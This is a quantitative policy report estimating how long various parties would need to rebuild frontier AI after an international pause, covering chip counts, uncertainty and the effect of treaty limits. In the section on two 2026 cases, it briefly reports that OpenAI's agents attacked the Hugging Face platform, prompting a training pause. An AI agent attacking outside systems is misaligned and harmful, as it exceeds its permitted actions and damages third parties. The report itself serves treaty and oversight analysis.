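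| Step | Low (weeks) | Middle (weeks) | High (weeks) | Do more chips shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draining existing work | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | No |
| Network and software set-up | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | No |
| Test runs | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | A little |
| Pre-training | in D | in D | in D | Yes, until the batch is too large |
| Reinforcement learning, sequential part | 1 | 2 | 4 | Only the computing, which is in D |
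| Safety testing | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | Automated tests only |
| **Fixed time** | **3** | **8** | **24** | |

These values are judgements based on thin evidence. The high value for safety testing is about a third of GPT-4's six months, because a developer rebuilding a known model already has earlier results to compare against. The totals assume that each step starts only after the previous one ends. In practice, engineers would set up software on the first free chips while other chips were still serving customers, so the middle total may be a week or two too long.

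### When the chips arrive gradually

The formula has every chip starting on the same day. In a real rebuild they would arrive as services closed and contracts ended.

Suppose they arrive evenly over R days, and the full fleet would need d days for the computing. After t days, a fraction t/R of the fleet is at work. The average since the start is half of that, so the chips have done t × t/(2R) = t²/(2R) full-fleet days of work. The computing is finished when this equals d:

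**t = √(2 × d × R)**

This holds if the work ends by the time the last chips arrive, which requires d to be at most R/2. If d is larger, the fleet does R/2 days' worth of full-strength work while it fills up and the rest afterward, so the total time is d + R/2 days.

Suppose the fleet takes 60 days to arrive (R) and the full fleet could do the computing in 10 days (d). The computing then takes 35 days if it starts as the chips arrive, compared with 70 days if it waits for the whole fleet. Doubling the fleet without changing the 60-day arrival would reduce d to 5 days and the 35 days to 24, which is a 29% reduction rather than half.

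Only the rate of arrival matters here, because chips that arrive after the work is done don't contribute. If 50,000 H100e arrive each day, Astra's 26 million H100e-days of compute would be done in 32 days, whether the fleet eventually reaches 3 million or 10 million. By then 1.6 million have arrived, slightly more than Colossus 2 holds.

The formula assumes that a running job can take on new chips every day. Most jobs would have to stop and restart each time, so engineers would add chips in large blocks. In the worst case, the job can't grow at all. The fastest plan is then to wait until the whole run would take as long as the wait has. At 50,000 H100e a day, that means waiting 23 days, then running for 23 days on 1.1 million H100e. The total is 46 days, about 40% longer than with a job that grows. The critical batch size favors a growing job because it is smallest early in training, when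 the fleet is also smallest.

When an estimate uses this formula, the wait for chips is already in t, so the draining row in the table should be zero.

### Two cases from 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal moved a whole site to a new user without new construction. Colossus 1 alone could supply Astra's 26 million H100e-days in 87 days.

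The lease shows that a willing owner can hand over a site to a rival. It doesn't show how quickly the rival can start training, because the contract date isn't the date the first large job ran, and Anthropic may be using the chips for inference. SpaceXAI could also move its own work to Colossus 2, which it was expanding to about 1.4 million H100e, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. A government taking chips from thousands of cloud customers would be displacing people who hadn't agreed to leave and had no other chips to use.

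In the other case, OpenAI stopped and restarted training. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI had announced the pause on 18 August, so that run was on hold for at least ten days.

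This is the closest public example of a frontier developer resuming training after a ban, though the ban was self-imposed. OpenAI restarted when it was satisfied with its safeguards, so the length of the hold doesn't show how quickly its engineers could have restarted training. Its staff, chips, software and base model also stayed in place, whereas after an agreement lasting several years, many of the engineers would have left and much of the hardware would be new. The August restart involved only reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how long restarting a large pre-training run would take.

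## Worked estimates and their uncertainty

This section applies the formula to the whole world, to Google (as an example of a large cloud owner) and to China, each retraining a lost frontier model in late 2026. Here N is the party's own installed stock, and f is the fraction of that stock it moves to the rebuild. In the first section, f included the party's share of the world's chips, but here N already accounts for that share.

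### The inputs

For the world, N is the earlier projection of 34 million H100e in use at the end of September 2026. Assuming chips take one quarter to install, that equals the number sold by the end of June. Two other estimates of sales by that date are slightly lower. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* implies that makers shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If sales then grew 2.5-fold a year, another 13 million were sold in the first half of 2026, for a total of 33 million. The second estimate uses the 2.6-fold growth in the world's computing capacity, which was measured between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. Multiplying the 12 million sold by mid-2025 by 2.6 gives 31 million. All three estimates probably rest on the same Epoch sales data. Using 31 million would lengthen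 the computing time by 10%.

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If it still does, its N is 8.5 million. Its share could have fallen because Broadcom now has other customers for TPUs, or risen because Broadcom is shipping far more of them. DeepMind used about 40% of Google's installed chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. That leaves roughly 10% for search, advertising and other products. If DeepMind splits its chips evenly between research and inference, Google has the same mix of uses as the world, and the middle fractions again give an f of 25%.

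China's stock is harder to estimate. Its share by customs records is 10 per cent, which would be 3.4 million of the world's 34 million. But that share covers all sales since 2022, and export controls have probably made China's stock grow more slowly than the world's. Legal and smuggled chips came to about 1.8 million at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk counted chips from every route and estimated about 2.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and might lose in a dispute. The table uses 2.5 million.

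Utilisation is 35% for the world and Google, and 25% for China, which is the middle of the range assumed earlier for pre-training on Chinese companies' chips. D is the middle value for retraining, 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and r is the matching 16-bit speed. That value of D is based on 40% utilisation, so using 35% to allow for interruptions adds about a seventh to the computing time.

| | World | Google | China |
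|---|---|---|---|
| Installed stock, N (H100e) | 34 million | 8.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Reassigned share, f | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Chips in the rebuild (H100e) | 8.5 million | 2.1 million | 0.6 million |
| Peak speed, r (FLOP/s per H100e) | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Utilisation, u | 35% | 35% | 25% |
| Computing needed, D (FLOP) | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Computing time (weeks) | 1.1 | 4.4 | 21.2 |
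| Fixed time, S (weeks) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Reconstitution time, T (weeks)** | **9.1** | **12.4** | **29.2** |

The world has 14 times as many AI chips as China but would rebuild frontier AI only about three times as fast, because both estimates include the same eight weeks that don't depend on the number of chips.

| Reconstitution time (weeks) | World | Google | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.1 | 12.4 | 29.2 |
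| Twice the chips | 8.6 | 10.2 | 18.6 |
| Half the fixed time | 5.1 | 8.4 | 25.2 |

The estimate for the world depends mostly on fixed time. Halving the fixed time saves four weeks, while doubling the chips saves four days. The estimate for China depends mostly on the number of chips, and doubling them saves more than ten weeks. Google is in between. With these inputs, computing time equals fixed time at about 1.2 million reassigned H100e, or 1.7 million at China's lower utilisation.

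The value of f also matters most for China. If the Chinese government compelled its companies to give up 60% of their chips, it would need about 17 weeks instead of 29. Compelling companies worldwide to give up the same share would save less than five days.

A successor model needs about ten times as much computing, or 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in the middle case. Excluding any fixed time, training it would take the world 11 weeks, Google 44 and China 212. Only the 11-week run is practical. Google's run would exceed the nine months (39 weeks) that Epoch AI treats as the economic limit, so Google would probably reassign more of its chips or train a smaller model. China could not train such a successor on 2.5 million H100e.

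### The same sums for the end of 2025

Epoch's published figures for the end of 2025 need no extrapolation, so that date is a useful check. The calculation assumes that all three parties reassign 25% of their chips and reach 35% utilisation at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100e. The smaller run is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, and the larger is 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Four million of the world's 16 million H100e take part, and they deliver 4 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. At that speed, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 357,000 seconds, or 4.1 days.

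| Party and installed stock | Computing, 5 × 10²⁶ (days) | Computing, 1.3 × 10²⁷ (days) | T, 5 × 10²⁶ (weeks) | T, 1.3 × 10²⁷ (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 16 million H100e | 4 | 11 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| Google, 4 million | 17 | 43 | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| China, 1.16 million | 57 | 148 | 16.1 | 29.2 |

The larger run needs 2.6 times as much computing as the smaller one, which adds less than a week to the world's rebuild and 13 weeks to China's. China's stock of 1.16 million includes only chips it acquired legally. Adding the central estimate for smuggled chips raises the stock to 1.82 million and shortens China's smaller run from 57 days to 36.

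These figures assume that every reassigned chip starts on the same day. If the chips instead arrive evenly over four weeks, the formula for gradual arrival gives a computing time of √(2 × 4.1 × 28), or about 15 days, for the world and the smaller run. That is nearly four times the 4.1 days needed when all the chips start together. The 15 days already include the wait for chips, so the week for draining existing work is subtracted from S, and T rises only from 8.6 weeks to 9.2.

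Google's run is too long for the square-root formula, because it would still be going when the last chips arrived. The other rule applies and adds half the handover time, or 14 days, which raises Google's estimate from 17 days to 31 and China's from 57 to 71. A slow handover therefore delays a party with few chips by at most two weeks, a small part of its total.

A four-day run is also well outside anyone's experience. The late-2026 world case has 34 times as many chips as GPT-6 Astra's 105-day run used, so simple division gives three days to repeat that run. The batch-size rule from the previous section gives eight days if OpenAI's batch was a twentieth of the critical size and 23 days if it was a quarter. Even these longer estimates assume that 8.5 million H100e could work on one job, but the largest single site has about 1.5 million.

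So the computing would more likely take the world one to three weeks than a few days, and the rebuild would likely take 9 to 11 weeks. China's estimate doesn't change, because its 0.6 million H100e is only about two and a half times the size of Astra's cluster.

### Combining the errors

None of these inputs is known well, and the uncertainty of each can be stated as a factor. If N is uncertain by a factor of 1.5, there is a 90% chance that its true value lies between the estimate divided by 1.5 and the estimate multiplied by 1.5.

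The uncertainty factor for N is 1.5, the typical width of Epoch's intervals. Utilisation has the same factor, giving a range of 23% to 53% around a middle value of 35%. The reassigned share has a factor of 2, which is slightly narrower than the 10–60% range given earlier. D has a factor of 4, giving a range of 5 × 10²⁶ to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is about as wide as the earlier range for retraining, but shifted upwards.

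Multiplying the four factors gives 18, which would be the error if every input were at its bad end at once. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four lie beyond the bad ends of their intervals is about one in 160,000. A better calculation treats each input as log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Computing time is a product and quotient of the inputs, so its logarithm is a sum and difference of theirs, and the variances of independent errors add:

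**ln k = √[(ln k_N)² + (ln k_f)² + (ln k_u)² + (ln k_D)²]**

Each k is the factor either way for that input, and the k on the left is the factor for computing time.

| Input | Factor either way | Logarithm | Square | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed stock, N | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 6% |
| Reassigned share, f | 2 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 18% |
| Utilisation, u | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 6% |
| Computing needed, D | 4 | 1.39 | 1.92 | 70% |
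| **Computing time** | **5.2** | **1.65** | **2.73** | **100%** |

Computing time is therefore uncertain by about a factor of five either way, and D accounts for about 70% of the variance. On a log scale, D's uncertainty is twice that of f, and squaring makes its contribution to the variance four times as large.

A perfect census of the world's AI chips would narrow the uncertainty in the overall estimate only from a factor of 5.2 to a factor of 5.0. Reducing the uncertainty in D from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2 would narrow it to 3.1. The most useful additional information for a government would be how many chips the leading developers used for their last models and for how long.

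The chip count needs more attention in an estimate for a single party. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a revision that raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36% but their number by only about 5%. TPUs make up about four-fifths of Google's computing power, so a change of that size would move Google's N by nearly 30%, which is still within a factor of 1.5.

For China, a factor of 1.5 may be too narrow. ChinaTalk claims only order-of-magnitude accuracy and attributes the uncertainty to smuggling and remote access. You et al. estimate the 2025 output of Huawei, China's main chipmaker, at 530,000 H100e (90% interval 450,000 to 620,000), so the part of China's stock that Huawei supplies is comparatively well known. If China's N is uncertain by a factor of 3, its computing time is uncertain by a factor of 7.

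### A Monte Carlo version

The formula for combining errors works for computing time but not for T, which is computing time plus fixed time, because the sum of two log-normal quantities is not log-normal. A Monte Carlo simulation avoids this problem by calculating T many times with randomly chosen inputs, and a spreadsheet is enough to run it.

1. Choose a median for each input and a factor k for its 90% interval. The medians here are the values in the first table, and S gets a factor of 3 around eight weeks, which gives about 3 to 24 weeks.
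2. Convert each factor to a standard deviation of the logarithm, σ = ln k / 1.645. The 1.645 is there because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its middle. For D, σ is 0.84.
3. Draw a random number z from a standard bell curve for each input, and set the input to its median × e^(σz).
4. Discard any draw in which f or u exceeds 100%. With these settings that happens to f about once in 2,000 draws.
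5. Put the five values into the formula and record T.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 10,000 times and sort the results. The 500th, 5,000th and 9,500th values are the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile.

One draw for the world might give 30 million H100e, a reassigned share of 35%, utilisation of 27%, a requirement of 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and 6.1 weeks of fixed time. The chips then deliver 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, so the computing takes 1.9 weeks, and adding the fixed time gives a T of 8.0 weeks. With 10,000 draws, random variation moves the 5th percentile by a few tenths of a percentage point, which is negligible compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

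For these distributions, the results to the nearest week are as follows.

| Party | T from the middle inputs | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 9 | 4 | 10 | 27 |
| Google | 12 | 6 | 14 | 39 |
| China | 29 | 11 | 32 | 121 |

Each median is slightly higher than the estimate calculated from the middle value of every input. Tripling an input adds more weeks than dividing it by 3 removes, so the sum of several uncertain inputs tends to be higher than the sum of their middle values.

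Most of the uncertainty in the estimate for the world comes from the fixed time, S. If S were exactly eight weeks, the interval would shrink to 8–14 weeks. Knowing only the computing time exactly would leave it at 4–25 weeks, almost as wide as before. For China, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the computing time. Setting S to eight weeks would leave an interval of 12–118 weeks, while knowing the computing time exactly would narrow it to 24–45 weeks.

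The 121-week estimate for China means that in the least favourable cases it could not rebuild this model with its present chips, and would have to settle for a smaller one or acquire more hardware. It isn't a forecast that anyone would spend more than two years retraining one model. Epoch AI estimates that buying chips takes roughly half a year, so an order placed on the first day could arrive before such a run ended. But even 50,000 H100s would add only 8% to China's reassigned chips.

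Some uncertainties are between distinct possibilities rather than a spread around one central value. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI wasn't sure whether this meant the power of the computers alone or of the whole building. Its simulation gives the first reading a 90% probability and the second 10%. Under the second reading, it divides the figure by about 1.1 to 1.7. A rebuild simulation can treat the number format the same way, with one probability for 16-bit training and another for 8-bit, as long as D changes along with r.

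Restarting a stored model, retraining a lost one and training a successor should each have a separate simulation. Pooling a restart, which takes almost no computing, with a successor, which takes 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, would produce a median that describes neither.

### Where independence fails

The simulation above draws each input separately, but several of them are connected.

If the analyst inferred D from a developer's chips and the length of its run, an error in u largely cancels out (see the previous section). Full cancellation reduces the uncertainty in computing time from a factor of 5.2 to 5.0. The link between D and r matters more, because drawing D at one number format and r at the other would add a spurious factor-of-two error.

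The parties' estimates share any errors in the chip count. Epoch AI warns that two companies' intervals can overlap even when there is little doubt about which has more Nvidia computing power, because both depend on the same uncertain Nvidia total. If Nvidia sold fewer chips than Epoch thinks, Google, China and the world would all take longer to rebuild frontier AI, but the ratios between their times would hardly change. A simulation that compares parties should therefore draw one Nvidia total and give each party its share. Growth rates are also less uncertain, probably because the same errors affect both years. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in agentic inference capacity, about 10% either way.

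D and f could be positively or negatively correlated. A party that discovers it needs more computing can reassign more chips, so D and f would tend to rise together. With a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, computing time is uncertain by a factor of 3.8. But a government in a great hurry might seize as many chips as it could and also settle for a smaller model, which would pair a large f with a small D. With a correlation of −0.5, the factor rises to 6.8.

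To add a correlation of 0.5 to the simulation, you can draw z₁ and z₂ separately, then use z₁ for the first input and 0.5 z₁ + 0.87 z₂ for the second. Epoch AI uses the same correlation between Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2024 and in 2025 when estimating the company's computing power, because an error in how the press defined one figure probably affects the other.

The fixed time S is correlated with both D and f. A party that has lost its engineers needs more computing, because it has to rediscover part of the method, and it also takes longer over set-up and tests. High values of D and S therefore tend to occur together, which raises the upper end of the interval. A high f also tends to go with a long S, because cloud customers' chips take the longest to free.

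The steps inside S are related too. Adding the low values for every step gives 3 weeks, and adding the high values gives 24. This assumes the steps go well or badly together, which is plausible because they could all depend on how well prepared the party is. If the steps were independent, the 90% interval would be narrower.

### Common mistakes

| Mistake | Error in computing time | Effect on a late-2026 estimate |
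|---|---|---|
| Counting chips sold as chips installed | About 20% too short | China: 25 weeks instead of 29 |
| Using 8-bit speed for a 16-bit run | Half the true value | China: 19 weeks instead of 29 |
| Giving an owner's chips to one user | 2.5 times too short for DeepMind | DeepMind: 10 weeks instead of 14 |
| Counting only the final run | Half the true value for retraining | China: 19 weeks instead of 29 |
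| Assuming chips run at peak speed | 3–4 times too short | China: 13 weeks instead of 29 |
| Leaving out fixed time | None | World: 1 week instead of 9 |

**Counting chips sold instead of chips installed** overstates the working stock by about 9 million H100e, the gap between the 43 million sold by the end of September 2026 and the 34 million at work. If installation takes two quarters instead of one, the gap nearly doubles. The table applies the same proportional error to China as to the world. The mistake is easy to make because Epoch AI's published total counts chips sold.

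An estimate can wrongly use a chip's 8-bit speed in place of its 16-bit speed, or the reverse. One source of the 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP used in the end-2025 check is an informal guess about Claude Mythos 5, based on 8-bit speed. If the figure was chosen because of that guess, r should be the 8-bit value, 2 × 10¹⁵, and China's time falls from 148 days to 74.

An estimate can go wrong by counting the chips a company owns instead of those it uses. Google had about 4 million H100e installed at the end of 2025, but DeepMind used only about 1.6 million of them. An analyst who assumes that DeepMind can reassign half of Google's fleet, rather than half the chips DeepMind uses, will calculate a computing time 2.5 times too short. The mistake is worse for OpenAI, which owns almost none of the 1.7 million H100e it uses. An analyst working from a table of owners would conclude that OpenAI could never rebuild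 anything. A smaller error is to include the chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models, which could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, according to Epoch AI.

Counting only the final training run, rather than the whole programme, underestimates the compute needed by a factor of two for retraining and four to ten for a successor. Overestimating is just as serious, because applying the factor of ten to a simple retraining would lengthen the estimate for China's rebuild from 29 weeks to more than two years.

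The four mistakes above all tend to make a rebuild look quicker than it is, so their effects add up instead of partly cancelling, as random errors would. For China, counting chips sold, using 8-bit speeds and counting only the final training run together cut the estimated computing time to a fifth of its true value, and the estimate for the whole rebuild from 29 weeks to 12.

Two mistakes make estimates too long. One is combining a party's own N with an f that already includes its share of the world's chips, which would make China's computing time about 14 times too long. The other is using the formula for gradual arrival while still including in S the weeks for draining existing work.

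### Published estimates

There is still no published number of weeks to set beside these, but several published figures bear on parts of the calculation.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in April 2025, projected 18 million H100e for the end of 2025 and 40 million for the end of 2026. Epoch later counted 20 million for 2025, and sales had probably passed 43 million by September 2026, so the forecast was too low by less than a factor of 1.5. It also uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for an H100 and 40% utilisation, so its inputs would give nearly the same computing times.

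A reader commenting online on the MIRI draft applied the same hardware formula to a much smaller cluster, calculating that 16 H100s at 50% utilisation would need 1,981 years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The formula here gives the same answer for 16 chips, which confirms the arithmetic but not the inputs.

ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate and its chip count both put China's total at about 2.8 million H100e, though the author acknowledged that both could be wrong in ways that happen to match. Using 2.8 million instead of 2.5 million shortens China's estimated rebuild from 29 weeks to 27.

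Gan's follower country needs 12 months, longer than the 32-week median for China here, but in this calculation China is repeating work it has already done. A Chinese developer that had never trained a frontier model would be closer to Gan's case, and its D would be nearer the value for a successor.

*AI breakout time*, a proposal from September 2026, recommends that an AI pause aim for a breakout time of two to three years, so that the true time is still at least one year if the estimate is badly wrong. It measures the time from permitted models to dangerous capabilities, not the time to rebuild frontier AI, and it gives no calculation from chips. But its margin of three to one roughly matches the simulation, in which the median time for each party is 2.5 to 3 times the 5th percentile. The margin would be too small for a party whose rebuild time was nearly all computing. Computing time is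 uncertain by a factor of five either way, so a government would need a central estimate of about five years for such a party to be 95% confident of having at least one year.

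## How the limits in an agreement change the estimate

An agreement can cap training runs, the size of clusters, the total number of chips or chip production. It can also ban research into better methods or require developers to delete their weights. These limits affect different terms of the formula, and some barely affect it.

To compare the limits, suppose an agreement takes effect at the end of 2025 and lapses three years later. China then had 1.16 million legally acquired H100e. A quarter of that compute would take 57 days to do a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and adding eight weeks of fixed time brings the rebuild to 16 weeks.

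### A cap on training runs

A training limit leaves every chip in place. If the stock then grows 2.5-fold a year, it is 15.6 times larger after three years, and the 57 days of computing fall to about 4. If methods also improve threefold a year, the computing time falls to three hours. No real job could use that many chips that quickly, so the three-hour figure shows only that computing time has become negligible. The eight weeks of fixed time remain, which is half of the original 16 weeks.

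China's stock may grow more slowly than that because of export controls. At 1.5-fold a year, computing time would still fall to 17 days and the rebuild to about ten weeks. A training limit would slow the rebuild slightly, because it pushes developers to move research chips into inference. That lowers the middle estimate of the reassigned share from 25% to 20% and would lengthen the original 57 days of computing to 71, but one year of growth would cancel the increase.

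The height of the cap affects whether and when a party breaches the agreement, but not how soon it could finish its model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for limiting or verifying AI development. Four of them cap training runs, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The best estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute is just under 10²⁷ FLOP, so a developer could retrain Astra without exceeding the highest cap. China's 290,000 reassigned chips would exceed the lowest cap in less than three hours.

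### A cap on the size of clusters

Two of those proposals also cap a cluster's speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 10,000 and 100,000 H100e at the 16-bit speed. At 35% utilisation, the 5 × 10²⁶ run would take a single cluster four and a half years at the lower cap and 165 days at the higher one.

Those times apply only while the agreement is in force. Once it lapses, the party can connect its clusters to each other, so the cap's only remaining effect is extra set-up work. In the formula, the cap then adds to fixed time instead of computing time.

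An agreement could also slow the links between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and a very slow link to everything else. Such a group can generate text for customers but can't take part efficiently in a large training run. According to the paper, this should need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access for inspectors.

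How much time this limit adds depends on how the operators slow the links. If they only change a setting, changing it back might take days. If they remove the switches and cables, the party has to buy and install new ones. CoreWeave once needed about three months to bring new equipment into service. Using that figure instead of the two weeks assumed for set-up raises the fixed time from 8 weeks to 19. China's rebuild then takes 27 weeks instead of 16, and the pooled world's takes nearly 20 instead of under 9. The added 11 weeks are the same however many chips a party has, so this is one of the few limits that delay a party with plenty of them.

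### Production and research

A production cap keeps N lower, and a ban on research into better methods keeps D higher. The table gives China's computing time after three years, with and without each limit.

| | Methods stay as they are | Methods improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stock stays level | 57 days | 2 days |
| Stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 4 days | 3 hours |

An agreement with only one of the two limits loses nearly all of the 57 days. If the chip stock stays level, a research ban that still allows gains of 1.5-fold a year would leave 17 days.

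If chip production stopped, the number of chips in use would keep growing for a while, because some chips already sold have not been installed. The late-2026 projection is 43 million H100e sold and 34 million in use. If China's backlog were proportionally as large, installing it would cut China's rebuild time from 57 days to 45. The stock would then shrink as chips failed. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and none were replaced, the rebuild time would rise to about 62 days after three years.

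*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, lets its governing council cap annual chip production. The cap should allow replacements and modest expansion, but not a stockpile that would shorten the path to superintelligence after a withdrawal. Chip sales between members have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment need consensus on the council, because a state could join, build a chip industry and then leave.

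The draft's case for a research ban starts from the threefold yearly gain. If that continued, inspectors would have to watch clusters a third as large each year to keep the same assurance, and eventually ordinary computers would matter. The draft also raises the risk of sudden jumps. It cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed 7.2-fold, which is about two years' progress at once. A production cap gives no protection against a jump like that.

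A research ban restricts a small number of people. The draft puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. If they spent years in other work, a party would lose some of its know-how, which would raise both D and the fixed time. This effect is probably real, but it seems no one has measured it.

### A cap on total chips

A negotiator would want to run the formula backwards, from a chosen computing time t to the number of chips that produces it:

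**reassigned chips = D / (t × r × u)**

With only about 45,000 H100e available, a party would need a year (31.5 million seconds) to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilisation. The same calculation gives the following chip limits for other run sizes and durations.

| Computing needed (FLOP) | Six months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 91,000 | 45,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 × 10²⁷ (retraining, middle value) | 362,000 | 181,000 | 60,000 |
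| 2 × 10²⁸ (successor, middle value) | 3.6 million | 1.8 million | 600,000 |

These figures count only the chips used in the rebuild. A party that reassigns a quarter of its stock could own four times as many, or 181,000 for the smallest run. But a treaty can't rely on a party holding back three-quarters of its chips. A government that reassigned 60% would reach the same speed with a total of 76,000, and a cautious negotiator would assume that every chip could be reassigned and cap the total at 45,000.

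That is under 3% of the chips OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. China would have to give up 96% of its legal stock, and the United States, with about 24 million H100e in late 2026, would have to give up 99.8%. A limit low enough that a party would need a year of computing to rebuild an old frontier model is therefore incompatible with commercial AI on anything like its present scale.

The successor row is less restrictive. A year of computing in that row corresponds to 1.8 million reassigned chips, or a total stock of about 7 million if a party reassigns a quarter of its chips. The United States would still have to give up 70% of its chips, but the rest could serve a large market. The cap would also have to fall as methods improved. If they improved threefold each year, the cap after two years would be a ninth of the original.

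Uncertainty lowers the cap further. The earlier estimates of D and utilisation are uncertain by factors of 4 and 1.5 either way, for a combined factor of 4.2. For 95% confidence that the smallest run takes at least a year, the cap has to be about 11,000 H100e instead of 45,000.

### Deleting the weights

Deleting model weights has the largest effect when chips are plentiful, because a party without its weights has to retrain the model instead of restarting it. Retraining takes the full time T, which is about nine weeks for the pooled world and 16 for China in the case above. A chip cap would add as much to the world's time only if it removed nearly all chips.

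Requiring developers to delete their models adds a limited delay, since anyone can start from an open model. Deletion is also hard to verify, because an inspector can watch a developer erase a file but can't prove that no copy exists elsewhere. An estimate made for a deletion agreement should therefore include two figures, one for a party that complied and one for a party that still has a copy.

The MIRI draft lets people keep using models from before the agreement, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, because many of those weights are already public. It limits further training of these models to 10²³ FLOP. Since nobody loses a frontier model under such an agreement, the only time worth estimating is how long it would take to build a successor.

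### The MIRI draft's numbers

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. Any cluster larger than 16 H100e must be in a declared, monitored facility.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that a limit on capabilities would be better than one on training compute, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, which might be too late. Because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model needs, MIRI sets the ban well below the frontier, at a training run costing about a million dollars. Another reason for the low limit is that MIRI expects an agreement to take a year or two to come into force, by which time 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a better model than it does now. The lower threshold is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident.

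The 16-chip figure follows from those two compute thresholds. At 8-bit speed and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. They cost around $500,000 in total in 2025, so few individuals own that many. According to the draft, a lower chip threshold would be even harder to enforce.

The reader who calculated that 16 H100s would need about 1,980 years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP thought the limit was a bit too low, since runs of that size had caused no catastrophe. The reader proposed aiming for 50 years instead, which would allow clusters of 64 H100s after accounting for a tenfold improvement in methods. One of the draft's authors replied that they were using different ceilings, 5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁴ FLOP, and that 8-bit training doubles the chips' speed.

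The reply explains the gap, but who is right depends on whether the research ban holds. If methods improve threefold a year, they use up the reader's tenfold allowance in about two years, and in less than six the computation needed for a 5 × 10²⁶ run falls to 10²⁴. Sixteen chips could then do in two years what would once have taken them a thousand years. If the ban holds, the reader's 64 chips look safe for decades, at least for the kind of model that existed in 2025.

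Neither number would affect an open rebuild much, because the 16-chip limit applies only outside declared facilities, and a party may keep millions of chips inside them. Gathering chips in fewer places makes them easier to monitor and switch off, but it also leaves them in places suited to training.

The draft accepts this trade. It says that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure if governments decommissioned the chips and the factories. But it holds that verification and a readiness to enforce can substitute for that delay, and that the benefits of running existing AI are worth keeping.

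To regain time when a state withdraws, the draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must hand over or destroy its clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it complies, N is close to zero when it leaves. If it starts a rebuild on the day it gives notice, it would finish retraining well within the year under the middle estimates (12 weeks for Google, 29 for China). The order in which chips leave the country therefore matters more than the length of the notice, and the largest clusters should go first. The draft also mentions a stronger option, mutual kill switches that would let the United States and China each shut off the other's chips.

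### The one-year target of the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the best-known agreement designed around a breakout time. Its negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated that before the deal Iran would have needed two to three months.

The calculation uses the same formula as here, dividing the work needed by the number of machines times the output of each. Enrichment work is measured in separative work units (SWU), and going from natural uranium to one bomb's worth of weapons-grade material takes roughly 5,000. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of its oldest type of centrifuge, each producing about 0.9 SWU a year, for a total of about 4,600 a year. At that rate, the work would take 13 months. Iran could also keep 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, which already contained nearly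 a fifth of the work, and starting from it would cut the time to about 11 months. Modest changes in the assumed output per machine move the result by a month or two, so this rough estimate is consistent with the official figure.

The one-year target covered only the time needed to produce the material. It left out the further time needed to build a weapon, which this formula calls fixed time. That was a cautious simplification for a country with few centrifuges. For AI in 2026, leaving out fixed time would remove most of the estimate for the parties with the most chips.

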